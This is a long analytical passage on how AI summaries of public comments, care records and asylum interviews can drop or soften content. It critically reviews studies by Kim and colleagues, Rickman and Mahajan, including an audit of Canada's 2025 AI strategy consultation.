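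The experiment used 16 names, four for each of four racial groups and split evenly between men and women. Each name appeared once as a street vendor and once as a financial analyst, making 32 identities. Neither job has an obvious connection to environmental rules, but they differ widely in social prestige, scoring 22 and 67 on a scale from about 15 to 89.

Eight models then summarized every version: GPT-4, GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3 and Llama 3.3. The main prompt was "Summarize this public comment". The experiment produced over 106,000 summaries, including those of versions with added writing errors and versions with no identity.

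For each summary, Kim and colleagues calculated how much the identity had changed its similarity to the original comment:

change = (similarity of summary with identity to original) − (similarity of summary without identity to original)

They did the same for sentiment, length and reading level. The table compares the average change for street vendors with that for financial analysts.

| Measure | Street vendor minus financial analyst | 95% confidence interval | Average summary | Standard deviation |
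|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the comment | −0.010 | −0.011 to −0.009 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| Sentiment, from −1 to +1 | +0.028 | 0.015 to 0.041 | −0.25 | 0.96 |
| Length as a share of the comment | −0.003 | −0.005 to −0.001 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Reading level in US school grades | −0.71 | −0.80 to −0.61 | 18.3 | 6.2 |

Summaries of what street vendors wrote were about 1% less similar to the original text, and their language was 0.7 of a school grade simpler. Kim and colleagues describe the change in sentiment as 3%, but it is only 1.4% of the two-point scale. The sentiment software scored most summaries close to −1 or +1, so about 14 summaries in 1,000 switching from clearly negative to clearly positive would produce a change of this size. Sentiment was also the least reliable of the four measures, and the effect disappeared when the prompt asked for one paragraph with three key points.

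The similarity gap was more consistent, appearing with all three prompts, in both proceedings and for all eight models. It ranged from about 0.9% for Google's models to 1.3% for Anthropic's, so an agency's choice of model affects the size of the gap. Kim and colleagues left out reasoning models such as GPT-5, and newer models have since replaced most of the eight they tested.

### How an effect can be nearly certain and tiny

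Kim and colleagues compared two explanations of the similarity scores, one with an occupation effect and one without. The data favored the one with an effect by a factor of 6.6 × 10⁶⁶. This is very strong evidence that the gap between occupations isn't zero, but the gap could still be very small.

The reason is that averages become more precise as the sample grows. When a researcher divides n summaries equally between two jobs, the uncertainty in the difference between their averages, called the standard error, is roughly

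standard error = 2 × s / √n

Here s is the variation that remains after allowing for differences between comments, models and names. In this experiment s was about 0.062 and n was 46,528, which gives a standard error of 0.0006. The gap of 0.0103 is about 18 times as large, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant if this ratio exceeds about 2. With only 500 summaries, the standard error would have been 0.0055 and the ratio 1.9, so the same gap would have missed the usual threshold.

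The gap is better judged against how much summaries vary anyway. It is about a twelfth of the standard deviation of their scores. If the scores follow a bell curve and someone picks one summary at random from each group, the financial analyst's will be closer to its source about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no gap.

All the summaries came from 182 comments and two job titles. The statistical analysis allowed comments to differ in how similar their summaries were overall, but assumed that the job title affected every comment equally. It therefore gives strong evidence about these comments and job titles, but much weaker evidence about other comments or occupations.

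An average also doesn't show how a loss is distributed. A gap of 0.01 could mean that every street vendor's summary had slightly different wording, which would hardly matter. It could also mean that one street vendor in 70 lost 0.7, nearly everything, and the other 69 lost nothing. An agency that must respond to significant comments could not accept that loss.

Kim and colleagues found one extreme case in which the similarity fell by 0.71. When the comment came from "Mary Miller, a street vendor", Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized it as containing no further substantive feedback. The same model had summarized the text properly when no identity was attached. The text was a copy of an EPA notice about chemicals, so the model may have treated the comment as a pasted notice with nothing added, rather than dismissing it because it came from a street vendor. The comparison was also with a version that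 had no name or job, so a comment from a financial analyst might have got the same response.

### Whether the job title itself explains the gap

The job titles themselves could also cause the gap, even if the models summarized all the comments equally well. In both examples that Kim and colleagues printed, the summary repeats the words "street vendor". Those words aren't in the original comment, so they make the summary slightly less similar to it. Repeating "financial analyst" also lowers the similarity, but perhaps by less, because comments on regulations often discuss costs and markets.

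In a simplified example, embeddings have just three numbers, for pollution, money and street trade. The comment is (3, 1, 0), and a perfect summary would be the same. If mentioning a financial analyst adds 1 to money, the summary becomes (3, 2, 0), and its cosine similarity to the comment is 0.965. If mentioning a street vendor adds 1 to street trade, the summary becomes (3, 1, 1), with a similarity of 0.953. The gap is about 0.01, close to the one in the experiment, although both summaries contain the whole comment. The numbers are invented, so the example shows only that a gap of this size could arise without any omission.

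The problem is easier to see with reading level, which Kim and colleagues measured with the Flesch–Kincaid formula:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

"Financial analyst" has six syllables and "street vendor" has three, so mentioning the job once in a 100-word summary makes the street vendor's version 11.8 × 3/100 = 0.35 grades simpler, half of the reported difference. Two mentions, or one in a 50-word summary, would account for all of it.

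The evidence for this explanation is mixed. In an exploratory analysis, the gaps in similarity and reading level were wider for comments of lower writing quality. That would make sense if those comments got shorter summaries, in which the job title makes up more of the text. But adding an identity hardly changed the average similarity of the Claude models' summaries, which suggests that repeating names and jobs had little effect on it, and those models still had the largest gap between the two jobs.

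Deleting names and job titles from the summaries before scoring them would settle the question, but Kim and colleagues don't report doing so. They report that the occupation effect changed by 0% when they allowed for differences between individual names. This isn't independent support, because every name appeared equally often with both jobs, so the names couldn't affect the average difference between jobs.

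If a gap remained after the titles were deleted, it could have two causes. Models may have learned to treat people in high-status jobs as more credible, or their training texts may contain more financial analysts than street vendors discussing regulations, which would make the analyst's comment more familiar. Kim and colleagues suggest both explanations and say that their experiment can't distinguish between them.

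### Names, gender and writing errors

Race had a statistically significant effect on sentiment and length, but the effects were tiny, disappeared with the other prompts, and depended heavily on which names were used. Kim and colleagues suggest that models were reacting to individual names. "Washington", for example, is also the name of a city and a president.

Inconsistent results don't rule out a racial effect. Summaries for people with Asian names were on average 0.015 less similar to the comments than those for people with white names, a larger gap than the one between the two jobs. But results varied so much from name to name that four names per group are too few to show whether the models were responding to a group or to a few of its names. Testing 50 names per group might be more informative than testing four, even with only a few thousand summaries instead of 46,000.

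Gender had no significant effect on any of the four measures. The experiment estimated the effect of gender less precisely than that of occupation, again because it used few names. For white names, the confidence interval for the difference in similarity between women and men ran from −0.025 to +0.012, so a gap as large as the one for occupation remains possible.

Writing errors made almost no difference. Kim and colleagues added misspellings, missing articles, wrong verb forms and similar mistakes to 94 lower-quality comments, at a rate of 2 to 2.5 per 100 words. The effects on similarity, sentiment and reading level were negligible, and length changed only slightly. This is good news for people who write comments in a hurry on a phone. Kim and colleagues expect the result to hold for people writing in a second language too, but such writers average about seven errors per 100 words, roughly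 three times as many as in the experiment. A few of the added errors, such as "he go yesterday", look like features of some dialects, but scattering them at random doesn't reproduce a dialect.

The quality of the argument mattered far more than any of this. Kim and colleagues had two models rate each comment from 1 to 5 for content, organization, language use, vocabulary and mechanics. For each additional point in the average rating, similarity between comment and summary was 0.094 higher, about nine times the gap between the two jobs. A clear argument is easier to summarize, so some of this difference is harmless. But education and free time help people write clearly, so a system that treats every name and job identically could still serve some groups better than others.

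*When “Government-Approved” LLMs Silence Citizen Voices*, a paper from a 2025 workshop at the AI conference NeurIPS, gives a much more alarming account. It also tests models that federal agencies are authorized to use, on 10,000 public comments, using invented profiles that vary the writer's age, gender, education, politics and location. It scores the models on an index where 1 means these details make no difference, and reports averages below 0.5, which it interprets as citizens' voices being represented "at less than half of parity".

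The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. The workshop paper reports that gendered wording such as "She urges" appeared only for women, and that a "strategic flaw" in one version of a summary became "incoherence" in another. Kim and colleagues' four measures could easily miss such changes, so both sets of observations could be accurate. The index is less convincing as a measure of lost content, because summaries can differ in wording and framing while including all the same arguments. A score of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that half the comment is missing. The abstract also describes the results as "initial testing" and gives no figures for individual models or groups. For now, the study by Kim and colleagues is the better guide to the size of these effects.

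### Women and men in care records

Gender made a clearer difference in a social care experiment that varied the gender of the person described, not the writer. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took social workers' assessments of 617 older people in London and made a second version of each with the gender swapped. For example, "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith", but the age, illnesses and living arrangements stayed the same. Four models summarized both versions at six maximum lengths. Two were older models, BART and T5, and two were small open models from 2024, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3.

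Rickman counted words related to several themes in the summaries. The source texts used these words equally often for men and women, so any difference in the summaries had to come from the models.

| Theme | Gemma: men | Gemma: women | Llama 3: men | Llama 3: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 15,065 | 14,391 | 13,618 | 13,696 |
| Mental health | 3,623 | 3,351 | 2,912 | 2,930 |
| Physical appearance | 2,014 | 1,832 | 1,844 | 1,854 |

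Llama 3 showed no significant differences, while Gemma used 5% more words about physical health and 8% more about mental health for men than for women. As with the street vendors, the average effect is small. Each word total covers about 3,700 summaries, so the difference in physical health is one extra word in every five or six summaries.

Individual pairs of summaries differed much more. In one pair, Gemma's summary for the man listed a hospital stay with delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while its summary for the woman with the same record referred to "subsequent health complications". Another pair described an 84-year-old man living alone as having a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility, and the matching woman as "independent and able to maintain her personal care" despite her limitations. Across all the summaries, Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and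 276 times for women, and "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women.

These differences were mainly omissions. Rickman checked the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases, across all four models, in which a term appeared in a summary but not in its source. So when a diagnosis appeared only in the man's summary, the model had usually omitted it from the woman's rather than invented it for the man's. Gemma's phrasing may have contributed, because it often began women's summaries with a phrase like "The text describes", and used the word "text" 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men. Sentences that start this way tend to name topics, as in "The text describes Mrs Smith's current situation and her healthcare needs", where the man's version reported a serious fall and a broken bone in his neck.

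AI summaries can also leave out the age of the people they describe. In *LLMs Do Not See Age*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2025) had three models, including GPT-4.1 Nano, summarize medical studies of children, adults and older adults. The summaries of studies of adults aged 18 to 59 kept the least information about age. A reader could then mistake a treatment tested only on that group for one that suits everybody.

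In social care, a missing detail could affect the services a person gets. Managers use records to decide how urgent a case is, and a manager who read only Gemma's summaries might send help to the 84-year-old man before the woman with identical needs. Rickman didn't test whether managers would do this. An assessment in person should correct some false impressions, although Rickman doubts it would correct them all, and it can't undo a delay before the visit.

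## The audit of Canada's 2025 consultation on AI

Most of the evidence so far comes from summaries that models wrote for researchers' experiments. In Canada, outsiders could check a summary that the government had published, because the government also released the replies it summarized.

In October 2025 the Canadian government gave the public 30 days to comment on a new national AI strategy. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the department in charge, asked 26 questions on eight themes, from research talent to security. It received about 64,600 answers from 11,383 participants, 83% of them individuals, and called the consultation the largest in its history. Separately, a task force of 28 experts wrote 32 reports.

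ISED published its official report, *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy*, in February 2026. It first used survey software to pick out keywords, topics and sentiment. It then built a pipeline with four language models: Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash. The models cleaned up the answers and sorted them into themes and subthemes, and staff checked the results at several stages. Some of the pipeline's text went into the report, paraphrased or word for word.

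ISED wrote that human review ensured "comprehensive representation of all perspectives", but cautioned that the report's conclusions don't give "a granular view" of the consultation. The only accuracy figure ISED gave is a success rate of at least 90% in sorting answers. *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*, an article on the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, points out that ISED didn't explain what counted as success. A 90% rate could leave about 6,000 answers in the wrong category, and even perfect sorting wouldn't show that the report included the points in each category.

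### Scoring each person's match with the summary

In *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, Mahajan (2026) audited the report's summaries of two themes: education and skills, and safe AI and public trust. Each summary is six sentences long. Mahajan joined each person's answers on a theme into one text, then removed French texts, texts of fewer than five words, near-duplicates and off-topic replies. That left 2,496 texts on education and 2,757 on trust. Most of the people who wrote them had answered on both themes, so the audit covers 2,861 people, about a quarter of all participants.

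The main measure is a coverage score. Mahajan turned every text and every summary sentence into an embedding, and gave each person the score of the sentence that matched their text best:

c(i) = the highest of cos(eᵢ, s₁), cos(eᵢ, s₂), …, cos(eᵢ, s₆)

Here eᵢ is the embedding of person i's text, s₁ to s₆ are the embeddings of the six sentences, and cos is cosine similarity. Mahajan called a person "excluded" if their score was more than one standard deviation below the average.

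Suppose a much smaller consultation gets three replies, and the summary has two sentences, "People want audits" and "People fear for jobs". Suppose each embedding has three numbers, one each for audits, jobs and schools. The embeddings of the two sentences are then (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0).

| Reply | Embedding | Match with "audits" | Match with "jobs" | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana wants audits | (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
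| Ben wants audits and fears for jobs | (1, 1, 0) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Chloe wants AI out of schools and mentions teachers' jobs | (0, 1, 3) | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The average is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.28, so the cut-off is 0.39 and Chloe counts as excluded. This is reasonable, because the summary leaves out her main point. Ben's score is harder to defend, because the summary includes both of his points but in different sentences, and the measure counts only the best single match. In the Canadian data a text could combine answers to three questions, so the same problem probably affected many people's scores.

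### How the baseline changed the verdict

The average coverage was 0.514 for education and 0.533 for trust. In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, Mahajan set a baseline by drawing six participants at random, replacing the six summary sentences with those participants' complete texts, and recalculating everyone's coverage. Over 2,000 draws, the random texts averaged 0.565 for education and 0.579 for trust. The official summaries scored 9.1% and 8.0% lower than the random texts.

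Mahajan put the chance of such a low score at less than one in 1,000. The published figures suggest the evidence is weaker than that. The random averages had standard deviations of 0.024 and 0.022, which puts each official summary about 2.1 standard deviations below its random average. If the random scores follow a bell curve, about 2% of draws would score that low.

The larger problem is that the comparison used texts of different lengths. A participant's whole text can be much longer than a summary sentence and touch on many more subjects. For example, a fourth person, Dev, might write a long letter that gives equal attention to audits, jobs and schools, with the embedding (1, 1, 1). If this letter were used as the summary, Ana would score 0.58, Ben 0.82 and Chloe 0.73. The average would be 0.71, higher than the two-sentence summary's 0.67. If the letter were cut to the summary's length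 and only the part about audits remained, Ana would score 1, Ben 0.71 and Chloe 0. The average would then be 0.57, lower than the two-sentence summary's.

Whole replies may have had a second advantage, because embeddings partly reflect style and participants write more like each other than like a government report.

In a revised version under the same title, Mahajan compared the official summaries with random text of exactly the same length. This time the official summaries had higher average coverage. The difference was statistically significant with some embedding models but not others, so it is fair to conclude that the summaries did at least as well as random text and possibly better.

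The revised version also added a more demanding test. Software selected extracts from some of the submissions, within the same length limit, and Mahajan measured how well they matched submissions the software had not used. The extracts matched these better than the official summaries did, both on average and for the worst-covered submissions.

| What Mahajan compared the official summaries with | Average coverage of the official summaries |
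|---|---|
| Six whole replies chosen at random (April version) | 9.1% lower for education, 8.0% lower for trust |
| Random text of exactly equal length (revised version) | Higher, but not always significantly |
| Selected extracts of equal length (revised version) | Lower |

The official sentences were the same in every row. The April result suggested that ISED would have done better to print six randomly chosen replies, but the revised result no longer supports that conclusion. Beating random text is still a low standard for a government report. The third row is more useful to an agency because it shows that a summary of the same length could have matched more of what people wrote. However, the extracts might be harder to read, and software that selects text for its coverage has an advantage on a coverage test.

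### Who was "excluded"

By Mahajan's definition, the summaries excluded 16.9% of participants on education and 15.3% on trust. These figures say almost nothing about the summaries. In any bell-shaped distribution, about 16% of values are more than one standard deviation below the average, so a superb summary and a terrible one could both "exclude" a sixth of the public. Mahajan also tried other cut-offs, and the results stayed close to what a bell curve would give:

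| Cut-off below the average | Bell curve | Education | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 30.9% | 31.8% | 26.4% |
| 1 standard deviation | 15.9% | 16.9% | 15.3% |
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.6% |

The definition determines roughly how many people fall below the cut-off, but not which people. Mahajan used software to group similar replies into clusters, nine for education and seven for trust, and had GPT-4o-mini label each cluster from its ten most typical replies. If the summaries treated all kinds of reply alike, about a sixth of each cluster would fall below the cut-off, but the actual rates varied widely between clusters.

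| Theme | Cluster label | People | Below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Critique of Educational Technology Implementation | 173 | 78.6% |
| Education | Opposition to AI in Society | 387 | 40.3% |
| Education | Holistic Education and Community Engagement | 304 | 34.5% |
| Education | Workforce Skills for Digital Economy | 335 | 0.0% |
| Trust | Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 88.1% |

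The first three clusters contained about a third of the people who wrote about education but 94% of those below the cut-off. This result, the audit's strongest, held when Mahajan changed the cut-off, and two other embedding models put the same clusters at a disadvantage. In the revised version, low coverage was again concentrated in criticism of educational technology and distrust of technology and oversight.

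Mahajan's April interpretation, that the summaries filtered out dissent, fits the data less well. One cluster labelled as sceptical had an exclusion rate of only 0.7%, compared with 50.2% for one favouring regulation. Yet the trust summary includes the case for regulating AI, calling for certification, audits, oversight bodies and strict regulation. Some people in the pro-regulation cluster may, like Ben, have spread their points across several sentences.

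Reading the summary sentences helps to separate real omissions from poor matches. The replies in the worst-covered education cluster included concerns about data exploitation and about companies taking control of educational technology. The six summary sentences on education mention neither concern, though they do mention job displacement, environmental harm and "cognitive dependency".

The trust summary is a less clear case, because its last sentence reports "strong skepticism toward generative AI" and demands for strict regulation. According to Mahajan, the worst-covered clusters contained people who rejected AI entirely or questioned the consultation's assumptions. The summary's last sentence covers distrust of AI, but not the view that no regulator could make AI trustworthy.

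Mahajan acknowledges that coverage can't distinguish an omission from a faithful generalization. A reply saying that AI will destroy the teaching profession might get only a moderate score against "concerns about job displacement", even though the summary makes the general point. The summary does weaken the reply and leave out teachers, so by the definitions used here it partly softens and partly omits what the reply said. Mahajan therefore treats low coverage as a reason to investigate, not as proof of an omission.

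The consultation's questions may also have contributed to the pattern. ISED asked which skills a modern digital economy requires and how Canada can build public trust in AI. People who accepted the premises of these questions wrote about skills and trust, and the summaries covered the same topics. A reply that rejected the premises would match such a summary poorly, whether a model or a civil servant wrote the summary.

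### Short replies and people with low scores twice

Mahajan also looked at how people wrote, adjusting for several other features of their texts. The shortest fifth of replies scored 0.039 lower on education and 0.037 lower on trust. Replies with more assertive language, such as "must" and "essential", scored 0.023 and 0.025 higher. Replies that hedged with words like "perhaps" also scored slightly higher on both themes. This doesn't fit DeliberationBank's suggestion that models overlook hesitant writing, although the two studies measured different things.

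Before the report came out, the legal scholar Teresa Scassa told meadowlakeNOW, a local news site, that AI might process formal industry submissions differently from passionate ones by people worried about their jobs. The audit doesn't test this directly, because the data don't show who had professional help with their writing. The effects of style were much smaller than the differences between clusters. For example, average coverage in the cluster criticizing educational technology was 0.325, or 0.19 below the average for the theme.

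Of the 2,392 people who answered on both themes, 154 fell below the cut-off both times. If the two results were unrelated, about 54 would have. Mahajan suggests that some citizens may be "structurally invisible" to AI summaries, but a simpler explanation is that people brought the same opinions and writing habits to both sets of questions. The paper's claim that the second theme replicates the first is also weaker because 84% of the people in the audit appear in both.

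### Wasserstein distance, recall and precision

Coverage scores each person separately. For an overall comparison, Mahajan used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much work it takes to turn one distribution into another. Each person is an equal pile of sand, and each summary sentence is a hole. The holes are all the same size and together hold exactly all the sand. The distance comes from the cheapest way to fill them:

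W² = the smallest possible total of (share of sand moved) × (distance moved)²

W is the square root of this result, and a lower W means a closer match. Because every response has equal weight, summaries score better when they give each view space in proportion to the number of people who hold it.

A summary that includes a minority view can get the same score as one that omits it. In a small example, three people are at position 0 and one is at position 1. If a two-sentence summary has one sentence at each position, everyone finds their exact view in it. But each sentence must take half the sand, so a quarter of the sand has to move from 0 to 1. W² is 0.25 × 1² = 0.25, and W is 0.5. If both sentences are at 0, the minority's quarter has to move from 1 to 0, and W is again 0.5.

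In the April version, the official summaries had distances of 0.706 for education and 0.684 for trust, compared with 0.671 and 0.665 for random participants. The trust gap is smaller than one standard deviation of the random results, so it is weak evidence of a difference. This comparison also used whole replies as its baseline, which gave the baseline the same unfair advantage as before.

Two further measures concern concepts instead of people. Software extracted key phrases from the participants' texts and from each summary, and Mahajan calculated:

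recall = (participants' phrases found in the summary) / (all participants' phrases)

precision = (summary phrases found in participants' texts) / (all summary phrases)

| Theme | Phrases from participants | Phrases from the summary | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 2,272 | 30 | 13.2% | 76.7% |
| Trust | 2,265 | 30 | 18.2% | 83.3% |

Mahajan argues that high precision with low recall is "inconsistent with good-faith compression", because a fair process would make the two roughly equal. But a short summary will nearly always show this pattern. If each of 30 summary phrases matched exactly one of the 2,272 participant phrases, precision would be 100% and recall would be 1.3%. The reported recall is higher only because one summary phrase could match several participant phrases. "Job losses" and "job displacement" also count as different phrases, so a summary can include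 an idea once and still miss most of the ways people expressed it.

Mahajan then had GPT-4o-mini compare 20 matched concepts per theme with how participants had used them. The model judged that 15 concepts on each theme had kept their meaning and strength, while five had softened on education and four on trust, mostly where people had expressed urgency, opposition or risk. This is more direct evidence of softening than the coverage scores, but it comes from few examples and a single model judge. Mahajan ran the judge five times and found that its answers agreed, but this doesn't show that they were correct.

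Another of the model's judgments looks doubtful. According to the education summary, respondents emphasized critical thinking "over narrow technical training". The model classified this as a reversal of what people wanted, because the most similar replies had asked for the humanities and critical thinking to replace AI-focused training. But the summary and the replies both favor critical thinking, so "softening" would be a better description.

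### Whether the models caused the loss

Mahajan attributes the gaps to the way neural networks summarize, but the audit can't establish this because it includes no human-written summary of the same replies. Officials wrote the questions, reviewed the pipeline's output and edited the report, so they could have cut points that the models kept or failed to restore points that the models left out. To test whether the models caused the gaps, researchers could ask civil servants to summarize the same 2,496 texts on education in six sentences, then compare the result with the official summary and an unedited one from the models.

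The task force reports provide some indirect evidence. For *An Illusion of Consensus*, law professor Geist (2026) uploaded all 32 to ChatGPT and Perplexity, asked for the main themes and disagreements, and compared the results with ISED's summary of the same reports. Geist found that ISED's summary consistently softened the experts' advice. For example, some experts wanted regulation quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow AI adoption and put Canadian firms at a disadvantage, but the summary describes "widespread support" for ethical safeguards and streamlined regulation.

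One of Geist's weaker examples is the claim that the official summary doesn't engage with the view that government should help firms by buying from them instead of giving them grants. ISED repeatedly recommends better procurement and describes government as a possible "anchor customer", but it leaves out the criticism that grants protect firms from market discipline.

Geist's summaries also came from AI, which suggests that models don't inevitably play down disagreement. But Geist explicitly asked for disagreements, and nobody outside ISED knows what ISED asked for in its prompts. The difference between the two sets of summaries could come from the prompts, the models or the officials who edited ISED's text.

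### What other readers found

The official report gives no figures for how many people held each view. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* counted keywords in the public submissions. Words about economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries and words about harms in 34.6%. Ethical harms came up in 32%, environmental harms in 27% and productivity in 21%.

These counts show which subjects people mentioned, not what they thought about them. "Privacy" counted as a harm even if the writer thought existing law protected it, and "automation" counted towards productivity even if the writer feared losing a job to it. BetaKit also suggests that ISED's report exaggerated the public's interest in productivity, partly because AI adoption is the second theme listed. But the report lists its themes in the order of the questionnaire, so a theme's position doesn't indicate its importance.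 The count is better evidence that the public was divided. ISED's report also acknowledges this division, but gives no numbers. The minister's office didn't tell BetaKit how it had weighted the responses.

In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, Scassa praised ISED for disclosing its use of AI and publishing the data, which made all these checks possible. Scassa also pointed out that people often spin consultation results without AI, but warned that describing a technical process can make the results seem more objective than they are.

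Scassa then followed the calls for regulation through the report. The theme summaries include "meaningful regulation", "strict regulation" and penalties for companies that break the rules. In the conclusion, Scassa found only "regulatory clarity", streamlined frameworks and a "general consensus" that trust depends on transparency, accountability and governance, supported by certification, audits and AI literacy. Scassa calls this consensus "rather convenient", since the government was probably heading that way already. The calls for binding law didn't disappear completely, though, because the conclusion also mentions "strict liability laws" in a passage about security.

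A still shorter version leaves out more of the public's doubts. The main report states that people "were divided between optimism for AI's potential and skepticism about its risks". ISED's web page of the same name reduces each theme to a few bullet points, such as "Require transparency, strong oversight and risk‑based certification". The page lists risks to address, but its bullets don't mention that the public was divided or that many people were strongly sceptical. Comparing the two official texts is enough to show this omission, without relying on embeddings or guesses about what the models did with the replies.

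Attard-Frost, a political scientist at the University of Alberta, also describes the result as a "false consensus" in *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*. Attard-Frost argues that the report mixes incompatible recommendations, such as strong regulation and rapid adoption, without indicating how often people made each one. The article lists what ISED didn't disclose, including its prompts, its criteria for sorting replies, its review procedures and how much of the report came directly from a model. If ISED released the pipeline's original output and the later edits, outsiders could see whether a model or an official had removed a point.

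Carole Piovesan, a lawyer who took part in an earlier federal consultation, told BetaKit that reports like this one are supposed to give "a flavour" of the discussion and of the direction of policy. Six sentences can do that without including every objection. This defence of the report is harder to reconcile with ISED's promise of "comprehensive representation of all perspectives".

Some perspectives never reached the models. More than 150 individuals and organizations signed an open letter criticizing the short deadline, the membership of the task force and the wording of the survey. According to Scassa, the group behind the letter announced a boycott and set up its own consultation. Comparing a summary with the submissions can't show that people who refused to take part are missing.

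The government launched its strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026, with protecting Canadians and safeguarding democracy as its first pillar. ISED's later consultation paper, *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, lists public concerns about privacy, job displacement, false information and the environmental footprint of AI, citing both polls and the 2025 consultation. The six sentences on trust also mention all of these except false information. Policymakers did hear those concerns, but they could have learned of them from the polls without the summary.

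## Whether omissions can redirect what institutions attend to

Canadian ministers could read opinion polls as well as the official summary, so a point missing from the summary still had another way to reach them. Other institutions may depend more heavily on a summary. The argument that AI summaries could change what governments notice has five steps:

1. Officials read the summary instead of the source.
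2. The summary loses some kinds of content more often than others.
3. Summaries in different offices lose the same kinds of content.
4. Readers don't notice what is missing.
5. What officials notice affects what they decide.

Something that one office overlooks would escape a whole government's attention only if the other offices missed it too. The evidence for the five steps is uneven, and no study seems to trace an omission in an AI summary through to a changed policy.

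### How issues stay off the agenda

The idea that power includes keeping subjects from coming up is much older than language models. Around 1960, researchers disagreed about who ran American cities. Sociologists mostly found that a few people held power, while political scientists mostly found that it was widely spread. The political scientists studied concrete decisions to see who got proposals passed or blocked. In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) objected that this method misses issues that never reach a decision.

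Bachrach and Baratz took one of their examples from New Haven, Connecticut. The political scientist Robert Dahl had observed that a citizens' commission there never vetoed the mayor's proposals, and concluded that it had almost no power. They replied that the commission might equally have been so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would oppose, which would have produced the same list of decisions.

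An omission from a summary could have a similar effect. If a minister never hears that exhaust fumes are damaging a church's frescoes, the question of protecting them doesn't come up, so there is no refusal for anyone to challenge.

Bachrach and Baratz were mainly interested in people who benefit from keeping an issue quiet and work to do so. A language model has no such stake. But Bachrach and Baratz add in a footnote that a group can dominate without being conscious of it, because nobody has seriously challenged its position. The effect of AI summaries might be closer to this. If summaries always include the points in a company's well-written submissions, the company has no reason to suspect that other people's points are left out.

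Lobbyists, agencies, journalists, researchers and citizens give governments more information than anyone can use, so the difficulty is choosing which problems to work on, which is called agenda setting (Jones and Baumgartner, *The Politics of Attention*, 2005). In a passage quoted in Washington Monthly's *low information lawmakers* (2015), the same two political scientists argue that more information makes this choice harder.

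They argue that specialists in a policy area tend to ignore facts that don't fit their view of it. When US farm policy aimed to raise production, for example, the people in charge ignored what pesticides did to the environment. Such an issue can stay off the agenda for years, until someone gets people outside that group to consider it and policy changes abruptly. In a related article, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) call this disproportionate information processing, in which institutions give too little weight to most signals and too much to a few.

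If attention is scarce, whoever or whatever chooses what goes into a one-page summary has some influence over policy. But Jones and Baumgartner are fairly optimistic, because American government has many competing sources of information. Congress, for example, has its own budget office because it doesn't trust the president's figures. On this view, an AI summary does the most damage when it is an official's only source.

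### Whether officials read the summary or the source

Some of the best evidence on how officials use AI summaries comes from British asylum cases. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, interviews asylum seekers, and a transcript can run to 50 pages or more. The ministry's Asylum Case Summarisation tool, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, summarizes the transcript for the official who decides the claim. The Home Office has measured how the summaries change officials' reading, although these officials are deciding individual cases rather than policies.

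The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week pilots in 2024. Officials with summaries logged 334 cases, and a comparison group without them logged 95. Those with summaries took 23 minutes (32%) less on average to review a transcript, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72.

In *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, Illingworth (2026) points out that the minutes saved are minutes of reading the transcript, and argues that the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the record. Norris (2026), the minister then responsible, stated in *Asylum*, a written reply to Parliament, that decision-makers must still read all the evidence before deciding a claim. But Alsherif and Deen (2026) write in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that nobody requires decision-makers to check the summary against the transcript.

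Officials may have saved time by skimming passages that the summary didn't mention, which is where an omission would matter. But people also read faster when they already know the outline of a story, and officials told the Home Office that the summaries refreshed their memory of a case. They still spent about 49 minutes on each transcript, so they hadn't stopped reading it. The pilot measured time, so it can't show whether they skimmed those passages.

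The asylum evidence therefore suggests that a summary can guide an official's reading without fully replacing the source. A summary is more likely to replace the source in a large consultation, because no minister has a duty to read 64,600 answers.

The Home Office also checked a sample of decisions and found that a similar proportion passed its quality review in both groups. It concluded that the tool hadn't made decisions better or worse, but it didn't publish the sample size. In the pilot, specialists read every summary before officials saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or had missing information. The result therefore applies only to summaries that had passed this check, which the full system doesn't have.

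All asylum caseworkers received the tool in April 2026. By the end of July, specialists had checked 203 summaries, about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases, according to *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, a report by the immigration law network EIN.

An omission in one of these summaries would first harm the person claiming asylum, but many similar omissions could also affect policy. Suppose 200 people fleeing the same country each mention that police there have started searching phones for messages in a minority language. If the summaries leave this out as a minor detail, caseworkers may not see a pattern, and the team that writes guidance on that country may learn about the searches months late.

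### How small losses could add up

There is good evidence that some losses are systematic, but their size varies greatly. Claude Sonnet 4 represented speakers in the middle of a debate less than half as faithfully as those at the start, while the gap between street vendors and financial analysts was about 1%. Small losses could still add up if officials summarize a summary and then shorten it again.

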